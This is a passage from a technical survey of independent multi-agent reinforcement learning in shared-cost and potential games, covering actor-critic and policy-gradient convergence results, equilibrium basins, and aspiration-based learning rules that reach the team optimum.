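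The step sizes $a_k$, $b_k$ and $c_k$ all shrink over time, $a_k$ most slowly and $c_k$ fastest. For example, with $a_k=(k+1)^{-0.6}$, $b_k=(k+1)^{-0.95}$ and $c_k=1/(k+1)$, they are about 1/4,000, 1/500,000 and 1/1,000,000 after a million steps. The fast critic can therefore track the current values of the agent's actions as if the other agents' policies were fixed. The actors respond to these values as if the slow critic's estimates were fixed, so in each state the agents in effect apply a version of fictitious play to a one-shot game. The agents need no phase boundaries, but the proof assumes that they all follow the same step-size schedule.

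### Why shared payoffs are harder to analyse

Donmez and colleagues prove convergence to an approximate equilibrium both for two-agent zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, and for shared-payoff games with any number of agents. The zero-sum proof is easier because a one-shot zero-sum game has only one equilibrium value, so the slow critic's current estimates determine what its next estimates should be. Each update also shrinks any error in the estimates by a factor of at least $\beta$.

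In a shared-payoff game, the equilibria can have different values. In the two-by-two game, for example, the agents may settle on a cost of 1 or −1, and their choice in one state affects the values of all the states that lead to it. The slow critic therefore has no unique target, and its errors need not shrink. The proof instead relies on each agent's best reply also benefiting the others. The estimated values can fall only because of tracking errors, and the total effect of these errors fades over time. The values are also bounded above, so they converge. Each state then becomes a fixed shared-payoff game, in which fictitious play reaches an equilibrium.

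Because the agents never stop exploring, the equilibrium is only approximate. In the long run, no agent can raise its total discounted payoff by changing its policy alone by more than

$$\frac{2\rho}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\max|r|$$

where $\max|r|$ is the largest expected payoff of a single step in absolute value. With payoffs between 0 and 1, $\rho=0.002$ and $\beta=0.8$, the bound is 0.1, which is 2 per cent of the highest possible total of 5. With $\beta=0.99$, it is 40 out of a possible 100. Patient agents therefore have to explore very little if the guarantee is to be useful, which slows their learning.

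The theorem also requires that the system can move from any state to any other in a single step, whatever the agents do. Decentralized Q-learning requires only that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other. The machine that is certain to run well if both agents work violates the stricter condition, as would a robot that needs several steps to cross a room.

In simulations with three agents, three states and random shared payoffs, the possible gain from deviating, averaged over ten runs, fell below the bound of 0.1 within ten million steps. An earlier method for Markov potential games did about as well. However, the simulated slow critic used steps of $10/(k+1)$, which were more than four times as large as the actor's for almost the whole run. The proof assumes the opposite order of speeds, which would have set in only after about $10^{20}$ steps, so the good results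 do not depend on that order. The simulations measured how close the agents were to an equilibrium but did not compare its payoff with the team optimum.

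## Independent policy gradients

Agents can also improve their policies in small steps, without working out a best reply. In a policy gradient method, each agent treats its action probabilities as adjustable numbers and keeps shifting them in the direction that lowers its own long-run cost fastest. If the agents share the cost and take small steps, their simultaneous moves lower it, whereas simultaneous best replies can make two agents cycle through the same policies.

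### One gradient in separate blocks

Let $J(\boldsymbol{\pi})$ be the shared long-run cost, averaged over a distribution of starting states. Its gradient lists the partial derivatives with respect to all the agents' action probabilities, and we can sort this list by agent:

$$\nabla J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \big(\nabla_{\pi^1}J(\boldsymbol{\pi}),\;\dots,\;\nabla_{\pi^N}J(\boldsymbol{\pi})\big)$$

Agent $i$'s gradient is the derivative of its cost with respect to its own probabilities. Since that cost is $J$, the gradient is block $i$ of $\nabla J(\boldsymbol{\pi})$. If every agent takes a step of size $\eta$ against its own block, the joint policy moves by $-\eta\nabla J(\boldsymbol{\pi})$, which is the same update a single program controlling all the probabilities would make by gradient descent on $J$.

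A step can push probabilities below 0 or above 1, so each agent then moves to the nearest valid policy, an operation called projection. As Leonardos and colleagues show, this doesn't disturb the equivalence. The squared distance between two joint policies is the sum of the agents' squared distances, so the nearest valid joint policy is made up of each agent's nearest valid policy. The whole team's update is therefore

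$$\boldsymbol{\pi}_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(\boldsymbol{\pi}_k-\eta\,\nabla J(\boldsymbol{\pi}_k)\big)$$

If the agents use different step sizes, the joint step no longer follows the direction of steepest descent, but it is still a descent direction because each agent's block contributes a decrease in $J$. In a Markov potential game, the same argument applies with the potential in place of $J$.

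In the two-by-two game, the expected cost per round is $1+p+q-4pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play action 2. Suppose $p=0.5$, $q=0.1$ and the step size is $\eta=0.1$. The slopes of the cost in $p$ and $q$ are $1-4q=0.6$ and $1-4p=-1$, so the agents move to $p=0.44$ and $q=0.2$, and the cost falls from 1.4 to 1.288. Agent 1's move alone would have saved 0.036 and agent 2's alone 0.1. Together they save 0.112, which is 0.024 less than the sum, because $p$ fell while $q$ rose.

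The separate savings are proportional to the step size, while the interaction is proportional to its square, so a small enough step lowers the cost unless the agents are already at a stationary point. In this game, any step size below 1/2 is small enough. With a step size of 1, agents that start at $p=1$, $q=0$ alternate between that point and $p=0$, $q=1$ forever, which is the same cycle that simultaneous best replies produce.

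### Gradients of conflicting costs

Agents with different costs can also follow their own gradients, but each block then comes from a different function, and there may be no single function whose gradient is made up of these blocks. No such function exists in the game where agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 when the actions match and agent 2 incurs a cost of 1 when they differ, because the agents' mixed derivatives are 2 and −2, and they would have to be equal if both came from one function.

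With very small steps, $p$ then changes at the rate $1-2q$ and $q$ at the rate $2p-1$, so the point $(p,q)$ circles the only equilibrium, $p=q=1/2$, at a constant distance. With larger steps, each step multiplies this distance by $\sqrt{1+4\eta^2}$, and the point spirals outwards until it reaches the edge of the square.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) note this divergence in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* and analyse a modified method for two agents. Each update passes through an intermediate policy and uses slowly changing value estimates. The method converges to an equilibrium in both zero-sum and shared-cost games, and the agents do not need to know which kind they are playing. Its speed guarantee is much weaker, however. To halve the bound on the average possible gain from deviating, the agents need 64 times as many steps, compared with four times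 as many for ordinary gradient descent on a shared cost.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

The path of very small steps is called the gradient flow. In the two-by-two game it changes $p$ at the rate $4q-1$ and $q$ at the rate $4p-1$. Adding the two rates gives

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\Big(p+q-\tfrac12\Big) = 4\Big(p+q-\tfrac12\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is time. The distance from the line $p+q=1/2$ therefore keeps growing, on whichever side the agents start. If $p+q$ is above 1/2, they end at the better equilibrium, where both play action 2. If it is below 1/2, they end at the worse one. Only agents that start exactly on the line approach the mixed equilibrium at $p=q=1/4$, a saddle point of the cost.

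An equilibrium's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. The worse equilibrium's basin is a right triangle with legs of length 1/2, so it covers 1/8 of the square of possible starting points. If each agent draws its starting probability uniformly at random, the team ends at the worse equilibrium 12.5 per cent of the time.

This share depends on the miscoordination penalty. Suppose differing actions cost $1+m$ instead of 2. The expected cost becomes $1+m(p+q)-2(1+m)pq$, and each agent prefers action 2 only if the other plays it with a probability above

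$$t=\frac{m}{2(1+m)}$$

The dividing line is now $p+q=2t$, and the triangle below it has area $2t^2$.

| Penalty $m$ | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold $t$ | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| Worse equilibrium's basin | 12.5% | 28.1% | 41.3% | 49.0% |

The penalty doesn't change the cost of either equilibrium, so the team would gain as much as before from reaching the better one, but it reaches that equilibrium less often. The share approaches one half as $m$ grows.

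Agents that start by choosing at random, with $p=q=1/2$, always reach the better equilibrium in this family of games. In the climbing game, however, both agents' gradients at a random start point away from the optimal action, and small steps take them to the equilibrium with a payoff of 7 instead of 11.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that agents starting close enough to any strict equilibrium reach it in finitely many steps, even when their costs conflict. For the worse equilibrium of the original two-by-two game, played for a single round with costs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the guaranteed neighbourhood covers only starting probabilities up to about 0.0026, while the true basin of attraction extends along the diagonal to 0.25.

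### The gradient in a game with states

In a game with several states, an agent has to know how a change in one action probability affects the whole future. The performance difference lemma gives the answer. If agent $i$ alone changes its policy from $\pi^i$ to $\tilde\pi^i$, the lemma becomes

$$J(\tilde\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i})-J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\sum_x \tilde d(x)\sum_{u}\big[\tilde\pi^i(u\mid x)-\pi^i(u\mid x)\big]\,\bar Q^i(x,u)$$

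Here $\tilde d(x)$ is the discounted share of time that the system spends in state $x$ after the change. As before, $\bar Q^i(x,u)$ is agent $i$'s averaged long-run cost of taking action $u$ once. For a very small change, $\tilde d$ nearly equals the old share $d$, so the lemma gives the earlier gradient formula, in which the partial derivative for action $u$ in state $x$ is $d(x)\,\bar Q^i(x,u)/(1-\beta)$.

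An independent learner can estimate everything in this formula. It can count how often each state occurs, and it can learn $\bar Q^i$ from its own actions and costs while the others keep their policies fixed.

The same lemma shows how much an agent could still save when its gradient has almost vanished. In state $x$, let

$$g^i(x)=\sum_u\pi^i(u\mid x)\,\bar Q^i(x,u)-\min_u\bar Q^i(x,u)$$

The term $g^i(x)$ is the average Q-value of agent $i$'s current actions at $x$ minus the lowest Q-value there, so it is never negative. By the gradient formula, the largest first-order reduction in cost from changing agent $i$'s policy is $G^i=\frac{1}{1-\beta}\sum_x d(x)\,g^i(x)$.

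Now let agent $i$ switch to a best reply, and let $d^*(x)$ be the resulting time shares. In each state, the switch changes the average Q-value by at most $g^i(x)$. The agent's true saving is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}\sum_x d^*(x)\,g^i(x)\;\le\;\max_x\frac{d^*(x)}{d(x)}\;G^i\;\le\;M\,G^i$$

where $M$ is the largest ratio of time shares in any state under any two joint policies. This inequality is called gradient dominance. If $G^i$ is zero for every agent and $M$ is finite, no agent can save anything by deviating alone, so a stationary point is an equilibrium.

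The number $M$ measures how well policies cover the states. It is infinite if some policy never reaches a state that another policy visits. A designer can prevent this by giving every state a chance of being the starting state. With 100 equally likely starting states and a discount factor of 0.9, every policy spends at least 0.001 of its discounted time in each state, so $M$ is at most 1,000.

### Why several agents can miss the optimum

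With several agents, gradient dominance covers only changes by one of them, so a stationary point need not be a global optimum, as it is for a single agent. A simultaneous change brings in an interaction that no agent's gradient contains. In the two-by-two game, a move from $(p,q)$ to $(p',q')$ changes the cost by exactly

$$(p'-p)(1-4q)+(q'-q)(1-4p)-4(p'-p)(q'-q)$$

Moving from the worse equilibrium at $(0,0)$ to the better one at $(1,1)$ changes the shared cost by $1+1-4=-2$. The first two terms come from the agents' individual gradients, which alone would imply an increase of 2. The last term, a saving of 4, is zero unless both agents move.

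A central controller doesn't face this problem, because it can assign a probability to each joint action. If it moves a small probability $\epsilon$ from both agents playing action 1 to both playing action 2, the cost falls by $2\epsilon$. If independent agents each play action 2 with probability $\epsilon$, an agent that plays it usually does so while the other plays action 1, so the cost rises by $2\epsilon-4\epsilon^2$.

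The central controller's advantage requires many learning steps in large teams. *Gradient play in stochastic games* compares the theoretical bounds on the number of steps, which grow with the number of joint actions for a central controller and with the sum of the agents' action counts for independent agents. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, while their action counts sum to 50. However, the central controller's bound is for reaching the optimum, and the independent agents' bound is for reaching an equilibrium.

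### Convergence with exact gradients

Suppose first that each agent knows its exact gradient at every step. If the gradient of $J$ changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the policies change, then with step size $1/L$ each update lowers $J$ by at least $L/2$ times the squared length of the step. The total decrease is at most the range $R$ of the shared cost, so at least one of the first $T$ steps has a squared length of at most $2R/(LT)$. When a step is short, no agent can reduce the cost much, to first order, by changing its own policy. Gradient dominance then bounds how much the agent can actually reduce it.

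The saving that matters is the equilibrium gap, the most that any agent could save by deviating alone. Since step lengths shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ takes a number of steps of order $1/\epsilon^2$. Leonardos and colleagues and *Gradient play in stochastic games* proved this in parallel in 2021 for Markov potential games, and so for shared-cost games. In the second paper's version, the root-mean-square gap over the run is at most $\epsilon$ once

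$$T\;\ge\;\frac{64\,M^2\,R\,S\,\sum_i A^i}{(1-\beta)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A^i$ is agent $i$'s number of actions and stage costs lie between 0 and 1. The bound grows linearly with the number of agents if each has the same number of actions. Leonardos and colleagues' bound also grows linearly with the number of agents and with the square of a similar coverage coefficient.

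These guarantees are extremely conservative. For two agents with two actions each, ten equally likely starting states and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives 256 billion steps to reduce the gap to a tenth of the cost range. This calculation uses the general limits $M\le100$ and $R\le10$, and real games can need far fewer steps.

In an experiment by Leonardos and colleagues, independent learners converged with a step size about 6,000 times larger than the theorem allows. Eight agents repeatedly chose among four facilities, and each agent's payoff grew with the number of agents at its facility. If more than four chose the same one, all payoffs fell sharply and stayed low until the agents spread out evenly. The agents estimated their gradients from batches of 20 short runs. In all ten runs of the experiment, they learned to split equally between the two best facilities and to spread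 out whenever payoffs had fallen. They also did so when each agent had a different step size, but with a common step size ten times larger, they no longer converged consistently.

Ding and colleagues reduce the dependence on state coverage by changing the update. The ordinary gradient contains the factor $d(x)$, so an agent learns slowly in rarely visited states. They drop this factor, along with $1/(1-\beta)$, and let each agent step directly against its Q-values:

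$$\pi^i(\cdot\mid x)\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi^i(\cdot\mid x)-\eta\,\bar Q^i(x,\cdot)\big)$$

For shared-cost games with $A$ actions per agent, the number of steps then grows like

$$\frac{\tilde\kappa\,A\,N}{(1-\beta)^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $\tilde\kappa$ is a coverage coefficient that never exceeds the number of states. With 100 equally likely starting states, the state-dependent factor in Leonardos and colleagues' bound can be as large as a million, while $\tilde\kappa$ is at most 100.

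For Markov potential games in general, Ding and colleagues prove two separate bounds, one with a better dependence on accuracy and the other with a better dependence on state coverage. Their proof combines the two advantages only when all agents have the same payoff, as in a shared-cost game.

### Natural gradients

Many programs represent a policy by one unrestricted number per action and make each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its number. Plain gradient steps on these numbers can be very slow because the gradient for an action has that action's probability as a factor. If an agent almost never plays a good action, each step barely raises that action's probability.

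The natural gradient corrects for this by dividing the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in the numbers affects the policy's probabilities. In costs, the resulting update is

$$\pi^i_{k+1}(u\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^i_k(u\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta}{1-\beta}\,\bar A^i_k(x,u)\Big)$$

where $\bar A^i_k(x,u)$ is the extra long-run cost of taking action $u$ once instead of following the current policy.

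Suppose the two-by-two game is played one round at a time, with agent 1 playing action 2 1 per cent of the time and agent 2 playing it 90 per cent of the time. Agent 1's expected cost is then 2.6 lower for action 2 than for action 1. If agent 1 adjusts the log-odds of action 2 with a step size of 1, one plain gradient step raises the action's probability from 1 per cent to 1.03 per cent, while one natural gradient step from the same starting point raises it to 12 per cent.

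Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, show that the agents' separate natural gradient steps again add up to a single joint step. Because the agents randomise independently, the team's Fisher information matrix is block-diagonal, with one block per agent. Each agent can therefore invert its own block alone, and together these inverses form the inverse of the whole matrix.

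The theorem guarantees that the policies themselves converge to an equilibrium, not just that some policy along the way is close to one. It gives no convergence rate. Every action must start with a positive probability, because the update cannot raise a probability from zero. The proof also requires isolated fixed points, which excludes games where an agent has two actions with identical effects, since every mixture of those actions is then equally good. The permitted step size shrinks with the square of the number of agents.

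In Fox and colleagues' test, four agents travelled through a small network and received lower rewards when they shared a link. Natural gradient agents converged after about 50 iterations and plain gradient agents after about 2,000. With five or more agents, the plain method had not converged after 3,000 iterations, while eight natural gradient agents needed fewer than 100. Both methods used the same nominal step size, but the same step size moves policies by different amounts under the two rules, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

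The natural gradient is faster, but it can still lead to the worse equilibrium. In the two-by-two game, its flow changes $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)(4q-1)$ and $q$ at the rate $q(1-q)(4p-1)$. The boundary between the basins is the curve through the mixed equilibrium on which $p(1-p)^3=q(1-q)^3$ with $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of 1/4. The worse equilibrium's basin fills about 16 per cent of the square, compared with 12.5 per cent for the plain gradient. For example, agents that start at $p=0.01$ and $q=0.7$ reach the worse equilibrium under the natural gradient but not under the plain one, because agent 2 abandons action 2 before agent 1 has adopted it.

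### From 1/ε² to 1/ε steps

The first proofs for gradient methods guarantee that each step lowers the cost by an amount proportional to the square of the equilibrium gap. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, prove a reduction proportional to the gap itself. The sum of the gaps is then bounded by a constant, so their average over $K$ steps shrinks like $1/K$, and reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 requires 100 steps, compared with 10,000 under the earlier proofs.

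For a shared cost between 0 and 1 per step, the bound on the average gap is

$$\frac{2M'}{K(1-\beta)}\Big(1+\frac{2\sqrt N}{c\,\delta\,(1-\beta)}\Big)$$

Here $M'$ is one divided by the smallest fraction of time spent in any state under any policy, $c$ is the lowest probability that any agent ever gives to its currently best actions, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that ever occurs between an agent's best and second-best action values. The bound grows only with the square root of the number of agents, but it can be very large if $c$ or $\delta$ is small.

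In the two-by-two game, agent 1's two actions are equally good when agent 2 plays action 2 a quarter of the time. Agents may pass through such a point on their way to an equilibrium, and $\delta$ can then be almost zero even though the tie is brief. Sun and colleagues therefore prove a second version that requires the difference to be positive only in the limit. The $1/\epsilon$ rate then applies after a finite number of steps, but the agents don't know this number, which depends on the game and the starting point. In a test with three agents and random shared payoffs, the difference approached a positive constant.

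The result also assumes exact policy evaluation and isolated stationary points. Adding a term that penalises very small probabilities can protect against a small $c$, but it shifts the point where the agents stop. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, regularised methods of this kind made good progress at first but did not reach an exact equilibrium.

### Convergence from samples

Independent learners don't know their exact gradients, so in Leonardos and colleagues' method each agent estimates its own from random runs of the game. A run stops after each step with probability $1-\beta$, so the probability that it reaches a given step equals the discount factor on that step's cost. Each agent adds up its costs over the run and makes the actions it took less likely in proportion to the total. The gradient estimate used in this update equals the true gradient on average.

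A single estimate can be far off, however, because it divides by the probability of the action taken. If that probability is 1 per cent, the estimate multiplies the total cost by 100. The agents must therefore keep exploring, which limits how close they can get to an equilibrium, and they must take much smaller steps. Leonardos and colleagues' bound on the number of updates grows like $1/\epsilon^6$, and with the fourth power of the coverage coefficient and the square of the number of states. Halving the gap requires 64 times as many updates, compared with four times for exact gradients. The guarantee is for the expected gap. A version that holds with high probability requires many more updates, and going from 90 to 99 per cent confidence multiplies the bound by 10,000.

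*Gradient play in stochastic games* uses phases like those of decentralized Q-learning. In each phase, every agent estimates a small model of its induced decision problem, calculates its gradient from that model and takes one gradient step. Each phase lasts on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ steps, and the agents need about $1/\epsilon^2$ phases, which again makes $1/\epsilon^6$ in total. In the paper's theorem, both the phase length and the number of phases grow with the number of agents, so the total grows with the square of that number, although the paper describes it as proportional to the number of agents.

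Independent learners need this much data partly because the agents are coupled. Each joint policy update changes the problem each learner faces, so the learner has to collect new data every time, whereas a single agent in a fixed environment can keep using old data.

Ding and colleagues reduce the total number of samples to order $1/\epsilon^5$ and also allow infinitely many states. They assume that, under every joint policy, each agent's averaged Q-values are a weighted sum of known features of the state and the agent's own action. Each agent then learns only one weight per feature, using linear regression on $K$ samples per update. The regression error shrinks like $1/K$, but the equilibrium gap depends on the cube root of that error, so $K$ must be of order $1/\epsilon^3$. Multiplying by the $1/\epsilon^2$ updates gives the total. The linearity assumption is strong, because other agents'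 policies can make the averaged Q-values far from linear in the features.

| Work | Exact gradients | From samples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^6$ | Some policy during the run is close to an equilibrium |
| *Gradient play in stochastic games* | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^6$ | The root-mean-square gap is small |
| Ding and colleagues | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^5$ | The average gap is small |
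| Fox and colleagues | no rate | – | The policies converge to an equilibrium |
| Sun and colleagues | $1/\epsilon$ after a finite delay | – | The average gap is small |

A guarantee on the average gap means that some policies during the run are good, but the agents may not know which. If they pick one at random, its expected gap is also small. The last policy may be worse than the average.

### Learning without phases

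Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, analyses natural gradient agents in games that may have only an approximate potential. In one version of the method, the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples. In the other, they learn continuously. At each time step, every agent observes one cost and changes its policy only in the current state. Etesami notes that an earlier continuous-learning method has a proof of eventual convergence but no bound on the convergence time.

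Both new bounds limit the average equilibrium gap with high probability, and neither contains a coverage coefficient like $M$. With phases, the part of the bound that depends on the learning time $T$ shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it requires learning for about 16 times as long. With continuous learning, it shrinks like $T^{-2/15}$, so halving it requires learning for about 181 times as long.

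More data does not remove the other parts of the general bounds, which account for the distance $\alpha$ from a potential game, a fixed bias in the agents' estimates, and how much one agent's action can change the transition probabilities. Etesami obtains sharper results when the potential is the long-run value of some stage cost. Every shared-cost game meets this condition, with the shared cost as the stage cost, and has $\alpha = 0$.

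### Agents that see only part of the state

All these methods require every agent to see the whole state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* drops this requirement for games in which each agent has its own local state, including games with a shared cost. Each agent receives only noisy observations of its local state.

An agent's best action can depend on everything it has observed, but the paper limits each agent to its last $w$ observations and the actions between them. This works if old information soon loses its value. Specifically, with each new action and observation, any disagreement between two beliefs about the current state must shrink to at most $1-\rho$ times its previous size. In a game with $H$ steps, the limited memory then adds at most $8H^2(1-\rho)^{w-1}$ to the equilibrium gap, even when agents can deviate to policies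 that use the full history.

The algorithm, called soft policy iteration, repeats two steps. First, all agents hold their policies fixed while each estimates the Q-values of its own actions for every window of recent observations. Each agent then shifts a small fraction of its probability towards the action with the best estimated Q-value. In a fully observed shared-cost game with exact Q-values, this is also a joint descent step, because the agents' best actions together form the policy for which the gradient predicts the largest reduction in the shared cost.

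The paper proves that, with high probability, some joint policy during the run is an approximate equilibrium. The required number of samples does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. It is quasi-polynomial in the accuracy, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$. The proof also assumes that every observation always has some minimum probability, and that the agents' policies during learning visit the windows that their best replies would visit. Designers have no general way to check the second condition in advance.

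Even moderate windows lead to very large tables. In a game with 50 steps, payoffs between 0 and 1 per step and $\rho=0.5$, a window of 15 observations limits the added gap to about 1.2, out of a maximum total payoff of 50. With two actions and two possible observations, each agent's table would then have to cover about 537 million windows.

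## Learning rules that select the best equilibrium

Best replies and small gradient steps keep agents at a strict equilibrium even when a much better one exists. To leave it, at least one agent has to try a policy that raises the cost at first. Random experimentation produces such moves, but it also takes agents away from the optimum once they have found it. Some learning rules therefore make an agent experiment often when its costs are high compared with what it has achieved before, and rarely when they are low. The agents then leave bad joint policies quickly and spend most of their time at the best one.

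### Stochastic stability

Suppose the agents in the two-by-two game follow best replies with an inertia of 1/2, but at each update each agent picks a random action with some small probability. At the worse equilibrium, where both play action 1, a single random action can make their actions differ. From there they are equally likely to reach either equilibrium. The same holds at the optimum, where both play action 2. The agents therefore spend equal time at the two equilibria, however small the probability of a random action is.

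Now suppose each agent experiments with probability 0.001 at the optimum and 0.1 everywhere else. The agents leave the worse equilibrium about a hundred times as readily as the optimum, so they spend about 99 per cent of their time at the optimum.

A joint policy is stochastically stable if the share of time agents spend at it does not shrink to zero as random disturbances become ever rarer. If agents experiment at the same rate at both equilibria, both are stochastically stable. If the rate shrinks to zero at the optimum but not elsewhere, only the optimum is stochastically stable.

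### Aspiration levels

In a one-state game, agents can apply this principle directly to the cost of each round. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, Safe Experimentation Dynamics. Each agent remembers a baseline action and the lowest cost it has seen, and changes its baseline only when an experiment produces a lower cost. Suppose both agents start with action 1 and each picks a random action in 10 per cent of rounds. On average, they both try action 2 in the same round once every 400 rounds. The first time this happens, both see a cost of −1 and permanently adopt action 2 as their baseline.

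In a game with several states, a single cost reveals little about a policy, because the policy also affects later states. Yongacoglu and colleagues' algorithm therefore evaluates policies over whole exploration phases, as in decentralized Q-learning. At the end of each phase, every agent does the following:

1. It adds up the Q-values of its baseline actions over all states. This sum is its score for the phase, and lower is better.
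2. It sets an aspiration level, equal to the lowest score of the previous $W$ phases plus a small tolerance $d$.
3. If its score is no higher than this level, it switches to a random policy with a low probability $\gamma$. Otherwise it follows the best-reply rule with inertia.
4. If its score is above the level, it switches to a random policy with a higher probability $\kappa$. Otherwise it follows some rule fixed in advance, such as best replies with inertia or simply keeping its policy.

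The score can differ from the true long-run cost. In the two-by-two game with a discount factor of 0.9, agents that play different actions forever incur a cost of 20. But the agent that plays action 1 against action 2 has a score of −7, because its Q-value is calculated as if it will switch to its best reply in the next round. The optimum still has a lower score, −10. In every shared-cost game, no score is lower than the optimum's, because a best reply to any teammates costs at least as much as the team optimum, and an action that isn't a best reply has a higher Q-value than one that is.

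The finite window $W$ prevents a noisy score from misleading an agent permanently. If noise in one phase produces a score that no policy can really achieve, an agent that compared itself with its all-time best would stay dissatisfied forever. With a finite window, it forgets the false score after $W$ phases. But agents may also forget a good joint policy they have not visited for a long time and become satisfied with a worse one, so they have to keep experimenting occasionally even when satisfied.

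Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that for any $\epsilon>0$, the agents' baselines are team-optimal with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ at every sufficiently late phase. To their knowledge, this was the first such guarantee for independent learners in games with random costs and transitions. The theorem covers all common-interest games. The designer has to make $\gamma$ small enough for the chosen $\kappa$, then the window long enough for both rates, and then the phases long enough for all three. The theorem also needs conditions on reachable states, tolerances and random actions within a phase, similar to those for decentralized Q-learning.

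### Time spent at the optimum

The proof starts from an idealised process in which every agent knows whether the current joint policy is optimal. Let $G$ be the sum of the agents' low rates, and let $K$ be the product, over all agents, of the high rate divided by that agent's number of deterministic policies:

$$G=\sum_i\gamma^i,\qquad K=\prod_i\frac{\kappa^i}{|\Pi^i|}$$

At the optimum, each agent is already playing a best reply, so the agents stay there unless somebody experiments. They therefore stay with probability at least $1-G$. From any other joint policy, all agents may experiment at once and happen to pick their parts of an optimal joint policy, which has probability at least $K$. If $m$ is the long-run share of phases at the optimum, then

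$$m\ge m(1-G)+(1-m)K \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\ge 1-\frac{G}{G+K}$$

Suppose two agents have two policies each, with a high rate of 0.5 and a low rate of 0.001. Then $K$ is 0.0625 and $G$ is 0.002, and the bound guarantees that they spend at least 96.9 per cent of phases at the optimum. For ten such agents, $K$ is $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. To guarantee even 95 per cent, $G$ must be about 5 in 100 million, so each satisfied agent may experiment only about once in 200 million phases.

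The same argument gives an upper limit on the average waiting time. Agents that are not at the optimum reach it at the next update with probability at least $K$, so they wait at most $1/K$ phases on average. The limit is 16 phases for the two agents and about a million for the ten, which is more than 5 billion steps at 5,000 steps per phase. Adding states also raises the limit. Two agents with two actions in each of ten states have 1,024 policies each, and with a high rate of 0.5 the limit is about 4.2 million phases.

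These figures are bounds, and the true values can be far better. If there is one optimal joint policy and dissatisfied agents keep their policies when they don't experiment, one can solve the idealised process exactly. The two agents spend 99.3 per cent of phases at the optimum and need at most 8 phases on average to reach it. The ten agents need about 1,100 phases instead of a million, because an agent that already has the right policy usually keeps it while the others search. The ten agents can spend 95 per cent of phases at the optimum with a $G$ of about 1 in 10,000. Even so, the wait roughly doubles with each extra agent. Some growth of this kind is hard to avoid, since finding the optimum of a large coordination game is NP-hard.

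Real agents don't know whether they are at the optimum and must infer this from their scores. The proof therefore requires a window long enough that the agents have almost certainly visited the optimum within it. The proof counts only visits in which all agents experiment together at the low rate. For the two agents, the chance of this is one in 4 million per phase. By this reasoning, a 90 per cent guarantee would need a window of nearly 100 million phases. Yongacoglu and colleagues used windows of 30 and 50 phases in their simulations.

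### The simulation

The test game has two agents, two actions and two states, one with low costs and one with high costs. If both agents play the action whose number matches the state, the next state is low-cost with probability 0.95. Otherwise, it is high-cost with probability 0.95. In the high-cost state, the agents can incur a cost of 10 and probably stay there, or 13 and probably leave. With a discount factor of 0.8, the only optimal joint policy is for both to match the state. Three other joint policies are also equilibria: both always play action 1, both always play action 2, or both always play the action that doesn't match the state.

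Each agent has four policies, so agents choosing at random would be at the optimum in 6 per cent of phases. The table gives the measured percentage for four versions of the method.

| Aspiration level | Dissatisfied agents | $\gamma=0.05$ | $\gamma=0.01$ | $\gamma=0.005$ | $\gamma=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From recent scores | Best replies, $\kappa=\gamma+0.1$ | 63.8% | 90.2% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
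| From recent scores | Always a random policy, $\kappa=1$ | 43.2% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| Fixed | Best replies, $\kappa=\gamma+0.2$ | 64.8% | 90.8% | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| Fixed | Keep policy, $\kappa=\gamma+0.2$ | 24.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% | 91.4% |

For the first version with $\gamma=0.001$, the bound guarantees only 24 per cent, but the agents achieved 97.2 per cent. The bound ignores best replies, which evidently contributed much to the agents' success in this game. The second version does not use best replies. Its bound is 96.9 per cent, and the agents achieved slightly less, 95.2 per cent. This is possible because the bound describes the idealised process, and real agents sometimes misjudge their scores.

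The last two versions use an aspiration level that the designer sets in advance, and score each phase by an estimate of the true long-run cost. If the level is above the optimal cost and below the cost of every other joint policy, and satisfied agents experiment less and less, the baselines settle on an optimal joint policy with probability one. In the two-by-two game with a discount factor of 0.9, any level between −10 and 10 would work. A level of 12 would leave both agents satisfied at the worse equilibrium, which has a cost of 10. The stronger guarantee therefore requires the designer to know roughly the lowest cost the team can achieve.

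### Log-linear learning

Agents that have more information can find the optimum in other ways. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time revises its action while the others repeat theirs. In a one-state game it picks action $v$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-c(v,\mathbf{u}^{-i})/\tau}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how often it makes costly choices. In the long run, the agents spend a share of time at each joint action $\mathbf{u}$ that is proportional to $e^{-c(\mathbf{u})/\tau}$. With these shares, the agents move from any joint action to a neighbouring one exactly as often as they move back.

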